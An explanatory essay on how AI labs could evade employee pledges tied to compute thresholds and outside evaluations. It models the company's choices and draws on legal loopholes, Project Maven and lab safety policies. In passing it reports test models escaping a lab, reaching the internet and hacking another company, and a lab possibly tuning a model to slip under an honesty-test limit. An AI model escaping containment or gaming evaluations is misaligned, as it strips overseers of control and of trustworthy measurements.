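# How AI Labs Could Design Around a Known Employee Red Line

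## What an employee red line is and what it means to design around it

An employee red line is an act by a company that its employees have said in public they will not accept. Employees at companies building frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) have drawn red lines against certain military uses, and some have discussed drawing one over the speed of development. A red line may come with a pledge, a public promise to stop or refuse work if a stated condition, the trigger, is met. A red line shows executives what their staff object to, and a trigger also shows them when the staff will act and, by elimination, what the company can do without provoking them.

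A design-around exploits that knowledge. The company finds a course that avoids the wording of the trigger but still brings about what the employees wanted to prevent, which is the purpose of the line. The wording rarely matches the purpose exactly, because a trigger has to be something people can check. Nobody can measure a model's dangerousness directly, so drafters use a measurable proxy for it. A common choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. In some cases the outcome can occur without the proxy setting off the trigger, and a design-around makes use of those cases.

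No AI employees are publicly known to have pledged to stop work if their company takes a specified action, so nobody has seen how a company responds to such a pledge. Evidence has to come from similar cases: the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out which model capabilities require which safeguards, contracts with the military, AI law, and older thresholds in other fields of law. In each case, someone writes down a limit and a company with money at stake interprets it. The comparison is weakest on enforcement, because a regulator who decides that a firm has cheated risks little by acting, whereas employees who reach the same conclusion may have to give up pay and perhaps their jobs.

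### What employees did in 2026

In February, employees of Google and OpenAI published "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter urging their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. In the request, as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the signers do not say what they would do if their leaders gave in.

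*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post from May, comes much closer to a working pledge. It proposes that each signer promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months once at least N employees at every frontier lab have signed the same statement. It doesn't specify K or N. Signers could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse everything except safety projects. A website would verify each signer's employer, keep names confidential until the threshold was met, and meanwhile publish a running tally for each lab under a code letter.

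A head count triggers that scheme, rather than anything a company does, so a company planning its next model has no wording to design around. It could only try to keep its own number of signers below N, but that would block the whole scheme, which requires N signers at each lab. The provisional list of labs included OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the author thought staff at the last two might face closer government scrutiny. The scheme also has no organizer, since its author could not lead it and offered the idea to anyone who might take it up. The author also saw no way to authenticate a work email address without some risk to the signer.

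"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of July 28, drew many more people. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* when it had 1,224 signatures, and the developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. The signers asked governments to prepare, but did not promise to stop work or call for an immediate slowdown.

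OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It makes sense for employees to petition a government alongside their employer, but if a pledge is aimed at the employer, a company that helps draft it could write in a loophole for itself.

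The letter's style of wording would also work badly in a trigger. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, objected that a phrase such as "emerging risks" could refer either to today's security problems or to machines displacing humanity. In reply, thezvi defended the ambiguity as deliberate, because it let people who disagree about the danger all sign. That is a good reason for ambiguity in a petition, but in a trigger it would leave each signer to decide alone whether the conditions had been met, while the company offered its own reading.

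Staff at Google DeepMind in London have gone through a union instead. Fortune (2026) reported that their demands in May included an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and that the Communication Workers Union spoke of "research strikes" in which staff would not work on core products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that meetings with management left staff dissatisfied, and that two unions applied to a UK government body for a ballot on November 12. The company replied that it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that at the start of December the organizers still wanted a bargained right to refuse certain work. Such a right would let each person decide case by case, without obliging anyone to act when a given event occurs. The union presents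 the research strike as one tactic in a campaign against military contracts.

A personal pledge that doesn't specify when the signer must act can leave people arguing over whether the signer kept it. In 2018, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a pledge never to support the development or use of killer robots. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner writes that Dean publicly backed Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon. But Turner says Dean remains at Google despite his pledge, even though Google made its own military deal, which Turner considers unethical. This is one critic's account. The pledge as Turner describes it doesn't specify any event that would require a signer to take a particular action, so its wording can't settle the disagreement.

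### A sample pledge

With no real example to examine, an invented one has to serve. Nobody has signed or proposed the following text:

> We will stop capabilities work for three months if the company deploys a model trained with more than 10^26 operations before an outside evaluator has reported on it.

"Capabilities work" means work that makes models more capable, as opposed to research on making them safe. The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The line is meant to keep the company from using any unreviewed model that could speed up AI research.

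Employees might want this for two reasons. The July signers warned that AI companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. A model can also do damage before customers get it. As background to the letter, ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed the week before that two of its test models escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system. By late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) was reporting fears among staff at both companies about models they had not released.

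The sample turns that worry into things an employee could check, and each conversion loses something. Five expressions, which later sections test one by one, leave the most room for argument:

| Words in the pledge | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "deploys" | Whether use inside the company counts, for instance in its own AI research |
| "trained with more than 10^26 operations" | Which operations count, and whether a smaller training run can produce an equally able model |
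| "a model" | When an altered model becomes a new one, and who decides |
| "the company" | Whether the pledge reaches a partner, a customer or an affiliate (a company under the same control or ownership) |
| "before" | How the company may time the act, or divide it into steps |

The proxy can also call for a work stoppage when it shouldn't. If a company used more than 10^26 operations to train a weather model and deployed it without a report, that would set off the trigger, even though the model could do nothing to speed up AI research. Employees would then have to stop work over something none of them minds, or ignore their pledge and weaken the next one.

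The trigger's closing words require only that an evaluator has reported, not that the report is favorable. A company could receive a damning report on Monday and deploy on Tuesday without setting off the trigger. Many signers would be furious. But if the pledge's purpose is only to prevent the deployment of unreviewed models, the company has respected it, and the employees' mistake was choosing too modest a purpose. A two-page report by a firm that never had proper access to the model would also satisfy the wording, but it would defeat even that purpose, because there would have been no real review. Whether something is a design-around therefore depends on what the pledgers say they are trying to prevent, which is a reason to publish the purpose next to the trigger.

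### Crossing, hiding, repealing and designing around

A company that wants to put an unreviewed model to work has several ways past the sample pledge, and they call for different defenses.

A lab can cross the line openly by deploying a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and has no report. It then either accepts the walkout or bets that the pledgers will not quit. The pledge's wording covers this case, so the outcome depends on whether the employees keep their promise.

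A lab can also cross the red line and hide it, for example by falsely recording the training run as 9 × 10^25 operations. The dispute is then about what happened, so access to records and protection for people who report what they see would help, but better wording would not help much.

A company can repeal a rule it owns. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed from its charter a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that Google reversed its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Employees own their pledge, so management cannot repeal it, although it can press individuals to withdraw. A pledge whose trigger depends on the company's own policy ("if the company breaks its safety framework") loses part of that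 protection, because the company can change the trigger by changing the policy. The sample pledge uses a fixed number for that reason.

In a design-around, the company can disclose every fact and still deny that it crossed the red line. Suppose it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, finds other means to make it as good at AI research as a larger one would have been, and puts it to work unreviewed. Employees and executives may agree on all of this and disagree only on whether the pledge applies. At least one person at a large AI company has drafted red lines with design-arounds in mind. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI*, by someone who drafted red lines for Google's government contracts, predicts that colleagues in Google's cloud division "would push deals through any loophole" and explains that the language therefore had to be strong enough to withstand that pressure.

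A company that stays on the permitted side by waiting for the evaluator, or by training a model too weak to speed up AI research, has done what the pledgers wanted, so it hasn't designed around the red line. Designing around the line doesn't require bad intent. A lab may choose a smaller training run because it is cheaper, with no thought of the pledge, and the result can still defeat the pledge's purpose. Motive will matter in practice, though, because employees are more likely to walk out over a deliberate workaround than an unintended one.

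### A simple model of the company's choice

Four quantities are enough to show when a design-around pays. Let B be the value to the company of going ahead, and L the cost to it of a walkout. Let a be the cost of the detour, meaning whatever the company spends in money, delay or lost performance to stay outside the wording. Let q be the chance that the pledgers treat the detour as a crossing and walk out anyway. The company's options are then worth:

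- staying back: 0
- crossing openly: B − L
- taking the detour: B − a − qL

If B = 100, L = 150 and a = 10, all in the same unit, crossing openly yields 100 − 150 = −50, so the pledge deters the company. If the company estimates q at 0.2, the detour yields 100 − 10 − 30 = 60, and the company takes it. If it estimates q at 0.7, the detour yields 100 − 10 − 105 = −15, and the company doesn't take it. The detour yields a gain only when q is below (B − a)/L, which is 0.6 with these numbers.

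The same pledge from the same people can thus succeed or fail depending on how the company expects them to react to a course that the text does not plainly cover. Other changes can make up for a low q, but they have to be large. With q at 0.2, the company would have to lose 70 instead of 10 from the detour, or 450 instead of 150 from a walkout, before going ahead was no better for it than staying back.

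A pledge with too few people behind it won't deter the company, however it is worded. If L is only 80, crossing openly yields 20, so staying back is never the company's best choice. The detour yields 34 even at q = 0.7, and at q = 1 the company crosses openly instead. No wording can deter the detour unless L exceeds B − a, or deter open crossing unless L exceeds B.

The size of L at a real lab is uncertain. Top researchers are scarce, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized, and that employees say they helped move the company toward working with state lawmakers. The researchers' influence is hard to isolate, because executives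 were also responding to a public backlash and OpenAI attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology. The researchers also made their case by arguing, without anyone stopping work.

Signature counts are a poor guide to L. By Andrew Trask's rough count, reproduced by thezvi, the July signers made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Senior people were overrepresented, which would push L up. But the signers' employers endorsed or at least tolerated the letter, and it is unknown how many signers would give up three months of capabilities work. L may also be shrinking. A reader of the May walkout proposal suggested that progress might depend more on the amount of resources than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that labs still need their researchers, but that the window for a major impact may be closing. In the worked example,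 once L falls to 90, the company is no worse off taking the detour even if q is 1.

q also depends on what employees risk by joining. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* lists barriers that include dismissal, lost income and, for staff in the United States on an H-1B work visa, a 60-day limit for finding a new sponsor. Employees facing these risks have a strong reason to accept the company's assurance that the trigger was not met, and an ambiguous text makes that assurance easier to accept. A company that knows this will estimate q to be lower than the pledgers' public statements suggest.

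Pledgers also need to know when a company has designed around their red line. Under the sample pledge, they would have to learn how many operations a training run used or which teams are already working with a model, and a company may treat both as confidential. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a signal of how much dissent the company would tolerate. Her account doesn't connect the three to a pledge, but colleagues who saw the firings may hesitate to share the figures that would show whether a trigger had been met.

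## The view that a published line will be designed around

On the most pessimistic view, a public trigger mainly helps the company. Executives who might have avoided anything their staff could object to now know how far they can go, and they employ lawyers and engineers who are good at working right up to a limit. On this view, both a (the cost of the detour) and q (the chance that the pledgers walk out over it) are small in the model above. The writers who have made similar arguments were discussing tax, company accounts and the labs' own safety policies, so applying their arguments to an employee pledge takes some inference.

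### Going as close as you can

In 1930 the US Supreme Court decided *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi*, in which a seller had arranged its sales solely to avoid a state tax. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called that motive immaterial. He wrote that where the law draws a line, "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" without passing it. An AI company could defend a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations in the same way, arguing that the employees chose 10^26 and could have chosen a lower figure if they had wanted one.

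Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons face a similar problem. They can set their red line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Altman and Miller ask which weak points in each line a state could exploit to advance its nuclear program while limiting the punishment. For example, a red line at testing leaves a state free to build a weapon as long as it doesn't test it.

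### Creative compliance

Companies pay skilled advisers to find what a line still allows. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, uses the term "creative compliance" for obeying the letter of a law while defeating the policy behind it. The paper draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and on joint research with Christopher Whelan into company accounts. Advisers search a law for gaps, exemptions and rigid definitions, and rearrange the client's affairs to fit. Precise wording helps them because they can treat it as a recipe for avoidance.

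One of McBarnet and Whelan's examples is the "orphan subsidiary", which British companies used widely in the 1980s. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. Advisers split B's shares into two equal classes. A took the ordinary shares and its bank took the preference shares, and each appointed half of the directors. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so with three directors on each side, A would win any contested vote by six to three. B still met neither test, so its debts stayed out of A's accounts.

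In 1989 Parliament adopted a broader definition, based on whether the parent "actually exercised control", and chose not to define control any further. Advisers responded with the deadlocked joint venture, in which two companies each took half of a third company, claimed that neither of them actually controlled it, and left it out of both sets of accounts.

Employees who wrote a trigger could face equally skilled advisers, with fewer ways to respond. Parliament can amend a definition that has failed, but the pledgers would have to agree on new wording and collect the signatures again, perhaps after the company had deployed the model.

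### What a detour costs, and who would object

Most legal and engineering work costs little compared with what a frontier model is worth. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares the maximum fine under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, with OpenAI's valuation at the time. The maximum is $1 million per violation and the valuation was $730 billion, so one fine would be about 0.00014% of the company's value. A company with that much at stake could spend many times the fine on finding a way around a pledge.

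The low cost of a detour matters less than it may seem, though. In the worked example, where B = 100 and L = 150, a detour that costs 10 is worthwhile if q is below 0.6. If the detour cost nothing, that limit would rise only to 0.67. The pessimist's case therefore depends mostly on q.

There are good reasons to expect a low q. Pledgers first have to find out what happened, and they can't subpoena records or make anyone answer questions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with employees who have regular clearance and lets staff flag possible violations of its safety policy through an anonymous channel. But the company writes those reports and decides which of its unreleased models are risky enough to include. Even people who agree on the facts may disagree about what the wording means, and Gallagher points out that no independent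 body exists to settle such disputes over safety frameworks before a model ships.

Officials with legal powers also hesitate to challenge creative compliance. Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which began work in 1991, could challenge accounts that followed the specific rules but failed to give a "true and fair view". It announced that it would, but McBarnet found that a decade later it had never used the power for that purpose. The risks she lists for regulators include losing in court, which would encourage imitators, and facing a demand for compensation from a company whose reputation had suffered. She adds that companies can treat a regulator's failure to object as an endorsement and build on it. If pledgers let one workaround pass, the company may reasonably expect them to let the next one pass too.

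Staying back may also hurt a company more than the simple model assumes. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post whose author claims no knowledge of how the labs govern themselves, argues that a lab that paused could lose its top capabilities researchers to rivals that had not. Let D be the loss from those departures. Staying back is then worth −D instead of 0, and the detour is better whenever q is below (B − a + D)/L. With D = 30, the limit rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so a company that put the chance of a walkout at 0.7 would take the detour. For the sample pledge, D might be close to zero, because the company need only wait for an evaluator's report. It would be larger for a line that required a long pause.

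### Pressure to find that the trigger has not been met

If a trigger depends on a model's capabilities, the company can also avoid it by concluding that the model lacks them. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its responsible scaling policy, describes the temptation to do this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under such a policy, a company states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until the protections improve. Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) already warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks.

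By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the policy's higher thresholds within two years. People generally took the policy to require that, once they did, the company could protect them from theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it by a comparable amount. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have done the company extreme damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to describe the safeguards as on track. He says he doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

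Karnofsky led the rewrite that dropped the policy's commitment to pause, and he cited this pressure as one argument for the change. He therefore had a reason to stress how much the old policy distorted people's judgment and, as an employee, a reason to say that the judgments themselves were sound. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. Even so, the pressure arose at a company that had written its own trigger and employed people who believed in it. A company would probably feel at least as much pressure over a trigger that its employees had imposed.

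He also reports an episode that counts against the pessimists. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 protections because it no longer thought it could show convincingly that the relevant danger was small. More than nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The evidence was unclear enough that the company could have concluded it did not need the protections, yet it activated them. But it could meet the ASL-3 requirements and keep deploying its models, whereas the higher thresholds might have prevented deployment.

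In a passage that Gallagher quotes, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing providers behind frontier training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nineteen months later, which fits the prediction, though Williams and Freund note that the company kept the protections it already had. They also point out that the old policy contained an escape clause in case competitors did not adopt similar standards, so the commitment had always been conditional.

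Hermle and Leicht were writing about companies' own rules, but their argument about financial pressure also applies to an employee pledge. A company that faced the same pressure but could not repeal the line would have more reason to look for a way around it.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Training compute is a fair guide to capability as long as companies choose the amount for ordinary commercial reasons. If a walkout depends on that amount, the company has a reason to hold compute down and improve the model by other means, as in the earlier example of a run at 9 × 10^25 operations. Compute then becomes a poorer guide to capability because the pledgers chose it as their trigger.

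A safety framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025 may provide an example. As Gallagher reports, it ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. That score could result from tuning the model to get under the limit or from trying to make it more honest, and one result isn't enough to tell which. If xAI did tune the model to the test, the 49% would be a poor guide to how often it lies to users.

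Karnofsky writes that people who have to carry out a safety requirement they find unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and neglect its spirit, which he calls "goodharting." If he is right, a company's engineers will work around a trigger they consider sensible less often than one they resent, even if the two are equally easy to avoid.

### How often companies act on the motive

The argument establishes that AI companies have a motive and an opportunity to design around a published line, but there is little evidence of how often they do it. Gallagher's cases come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Such a record will miss most of the occasions when a company considered a workaround and rejected it, as well as workarounds that nobody outside noticed, so it can't show how often companies use workarounds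 or reject them.

McBarnet calls creative compliance pervasive among companies, but she also argues that loopholes alone don't produce it. It also takes people who see the law as something to shape to their own ends and feel no obligation to respect the policy behind it. That attitude can vary within a company. The person who drafted red lines for Google's government contracts expected it from colleagues in the cloud division, while a research team with many signers might refuse to build a workaround at all.

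Publishing a line also helps people who want its gaps closed. After Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, readers pointed out that a threshold about doubling the pace of AI progress could refer to either overall AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. Outside readers could not have spotted this ambiguity in a private rule. However, the company described the update as minor, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a gap worth billions of dollars.

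Pessimists can make their view impossible to refute by dismissing every case of compliance as one where too little revenue was at stake, so they should say beforehand what would change their minds. The strongest counterevidence would be a company that declared a trigger met despite ambiguous evidence, and then held back a model it could have sold. ASL-3 is weaker evidence because the company could comply and still release its model. Internal records would also count if they showed executives rejecting a feasible workaround because it would defeat the purpose of the line.

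If companies design around numerical limits, their models should cluster just below them, as firms sometimes do below legal thresholds. A smooth spread of models on both sides of a limit would suggest that companies were not designing around it, although some might be ignoring it. For employee pledges, the most direct test would be a case in which the pledgers discovered that their company had designed around their red line and treated this as a violation. If they walked out, or the company backed down because it expected them to, the pessimists would have to raise their estimate of q.

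## The view that a known line still constrains a company

A company that finds a way around the wording of a pledge still has to consider how its employees will react. A court that followed Holmes would let the company go as close to the line as it liked, but employees don't have to. They can look at a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations, conclude that the company has done what they meant to prevent, and stop work. They might lose pay or their jobs, but the risk would be much the same if they stopped work over a run of 2 × 10^26. On this view, employees partly choose q, the chance that they walk out over a detour, and the company can't lower it by hiring better lawyers.

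Pledgers can raise q by deciding how they will respond before any dispute begins. *Lines Will Move Further Away If They Aren’t Defined* is a forum post about the limits people set in their relationships, jobs and politics. It says that people who have to decide on the spot may persuade themselves that nobody really crossed the line, wait to see whether it happens again, or conclude that they should have drawn it further out. If they fixed the line and the response in advance, acting is the default and they need a reason not to. The post recommends writing down beforehand what would count as such a reason. It supports these claims with invented examples rather than data, and it concedes that a line means nothing if the person who drew it never acts.

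### What a detour can cost

The worked example set the cost of a detour, a, at 10. Public hostility can make it much higher, as OpenAI found in early 2026. The company had said it supported Anthropic's red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, then signed a Pentagon deal that allowed "all lawful use" of its models. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports dissent among OpenAI's staff, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI still said in April that it had the same red lines, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), but many people had already treated the deal as crossing them.

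Lost customers cost a company money whether or not its staff walk out, so that loss is part of *a*. If it raises *a* from 10 to 40, the detour is worthwhile only when *q* is below 0.4, instead of 0.6. OpenAI kept its contract, though, and nobody can say how much of the apology was due to employees and how much to customers.

Designing around the line can also take up researchers' time if they have to make up for the performance lost by keeping a training run under 10^26 operations.

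### One shared point at which to act

A walkout works only if enough people join, and each of them wants to know that the others will. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of coordination. He asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth's only advantage over many other places is that each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

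Focal points also matter between opponents. In Schelling's example, a retreating army may be expected to make its stand at a river because there is no obvious place to stop beyond it. The same reasoning explains why some limits hold better than others. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling observes that "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, whereas "no gas" is unambiguous. He adds that only the threat of retaliation enforced the understanding about gas in the Second World War. The Geneva Protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to. A pledge works in much the same way, since its text specifies when people should act but has no force unless they do.

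A vague line can make a walkout much less likely to succeed. Suppose 100 people have pledged to walk out, and at least 60 must join for it to work. If each independently has an even chance of judging that the company crossed the line, the chance of reaching 60 is about 3%. Real colleagues would talk to each other, so their judgments would not be independent, but they might talk each other out of acting as easily as into it. With a precise line and a known figure of 2 × 10^26, they would not need to judge whether the company had crossed the line.

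A precise line also helps a company that designs around it. If the line is 10^26, every signer has the same reason to act at 2 × 10^26, but they also share an excuse to keep working at 9 × 10^25. To keep q high in the second case, they need something else that they can all see at once, such as a vote on a set date.

Some evidence suggests that exact wording can bind a powerful counterparty. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei described Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. He wrote that near the end, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", which matched the use that worried the company most. If his account is right, the Pentagon expected the phrase to stop something it wanted to do, since it would have had less reason to ask for the deletion if it had planned to argue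 its way around the words. Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions, and the administration blacklisted it from federal contracting. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that eight months later it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But this was a contract term defended by a whole company, and employees would have to defend a pledge without a company's support.

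### Project Maven

The best-known case of employees changing an AI company's conduct is Google's exit from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to label objects in drone footage. Google won an 18-month contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal it behind a contractor, ECS Federal, The Intercept (2018) reported. After the news came out in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Executives had played the contract down as worth $9 million, but The Intercept found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year, so the employees had made Google give up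 substantial expected revenue.

Google then set its own limit in new AI principles, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, as quoted in *Google drops out of bidding for massive Pentagon cloud contract* (2018). That October the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying the work might conflict with its corporate values, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google won’t bid on $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing deal* (2018). The principles may not have been the only obstacle. A year later Google was still seeking certifications to handle classified data, according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019).

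Before the Maven announcement, Google had been pursuing the same cloud contract quietly for fear of a staff revolt, according to Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018). At that stage, this fear had made the company more secretive but had not stopped it, and secrecy lowers q.

Google's exit also left it free to host some of the Maven work. Google had said in 2018 that it would honor the existing contract and that it could not control every downstream use of its technology. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior executive, said that an unnamed company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's ethics review had approved the arrangement, and Walker described the transition as consistent with the company's principles. Trajectory Magazine's *Google to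 Separate from Project Maven* quotes the employees' letter as asking for a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors" would ever build warfare technology. Even that broad wording did not cover the new company, because it was Google's customer, not its contractor.

The Pentagon did not have to give up the project either. More than a dozen large defense firms approached officials with offers after Google's announcement, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*, and Lovely reports that Palantir took over the work. The protest therefore succeeded only if its purpose was to keep Google's own AI, rather than all AI, out of drone targeting.

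Maven is weak evidence about triggers in particular. The staff had not published one when Google signed the contract, so Google had no wording to plan around. They objected to an existing deal that everyone could identify by name, so they had a focal point without having to write a trigger.

### The drone-swarm contest

In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build technology for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms. Its submission succeeded, but on February 11 the company told the government it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing". In the full report, reprinted as UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a spokesperson says Google wanted to stay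 focused on work where its models are most effective, but does not address questions about the review.

If the review did decide the matter, it did so without a fixed rule against weapons, because Google had removed that rule a year earlier, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) describes. The petitions over the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic can't explain the withdrawal, since they came about two weeks later. Older objections from staff may have influenced the reviewers, but several employees on the project were disappointed to leave it, and it isn't clear how many others knew that Google had entered.

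Google's customers still seem to remember the 2018 staff protests over Project Maven. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the protests. Some feared that it might agree to a deal and then back out again. A court brief supporting Anthropic added to their concern. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Jeff Dean, filed the brief. A protest can therefore hurt a company years later by making buyers doubt that it will deliver. Google and the Pentagon nevertheless signed a classified AI contract in April.

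### Telling adaptation from avoidance

Companies reply that much of what looks like avoidance is ordinary business. Google says it weighs hundreds of government opportunities a year and bids on those that suit its resources. A lab may keep a dangerous model in-house because releasing it would be reckless. Employees who call every such decision an attempt to get around their red line will often be wrong.

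A useful test is whether the company would have chosen the same course without the line. If not, that doesn't prove the company evaded the line, because a company also changes course when it obeys one. The pledgers also have to ask whether the outcome they feared has happened.

| | The feared outcome does not occur | The feared outcome occurs |
|---|---|---|
| The company would have done the same without the line | The line made no difference | Honest adaptation, which exposes a gap in the wording |
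| The company changed course because of the line | The line constrained the company | Avoidance |

Budgets and training plans from before the pledge are good evidence on the first question, and so is the conduct of rivals whose staff have made no pledge. If a lab had already planned a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, the pledge did not cause it. If the lab cut a planned run from 2 × 10^26 the week after the pledge appeared, then spent heavily to recover the lost performance, it should explain why. When a lab has adapted honestly, the sensible first response is to tell it about the gap. If it then carries on, it can no longer call the result accidental.

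The test can be hard to apply from outside, as Anthropic's conduct shows. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that the company entered the same drone contest while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over its red lines. The organizers did not select it. The contest's later stages covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". According to UAS Vision, Anthropic judged that its proposal did not violate its red lines. The company was evading those lines if it trimmed the proposal to fit their wording, knowing that another contractor would supply the missing part, but not if it would have made the same proposal without them. Its public statements don't make clear which is true.

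Pledgers have a selfish reason to apply the test carefully, because their threat deters the company less if they might also walk out over an innocent decision. Let r be the chance that they mistake an innocent decision for a crossing and walk out even though the company has stayed back. Staying back is then worth −rL instead of 0, and the company prefers the detour whenever q − r is below (B − a)/L. In the worked example, a q of 0.7 made the detour worth −15, which was enough to deter the company when staying back was worth 0. If r is 0.2, staying back is worth −30, so the company does better to take the detour.

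### Whether employees still have this power

All of this assumes that a walkout would hurt, and Google's staff seem to have less power than they had in 2018. When news of the April contract leaked, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, later rising to about a thousand. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military and went ahead. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest. Lovely adds that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested a contract with the Israeli government. Management could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so anyone who quits over the contract has few comparable employers to go to.

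Lovely nevertheless thinks AI researchers are near the peak of their power, because labs can't yet replace them but may soon be able to. He also describes the "research strikes" that DeepMind staff have discussed, in which participants would keep making minor updates to avoid detection while holding back work likely to improve the core products. This would make joining safer and so raise q. It would also make the strike hard to tell from a slow quarter, and the company wouldn't change course in response to a strike it hadn't noticed.

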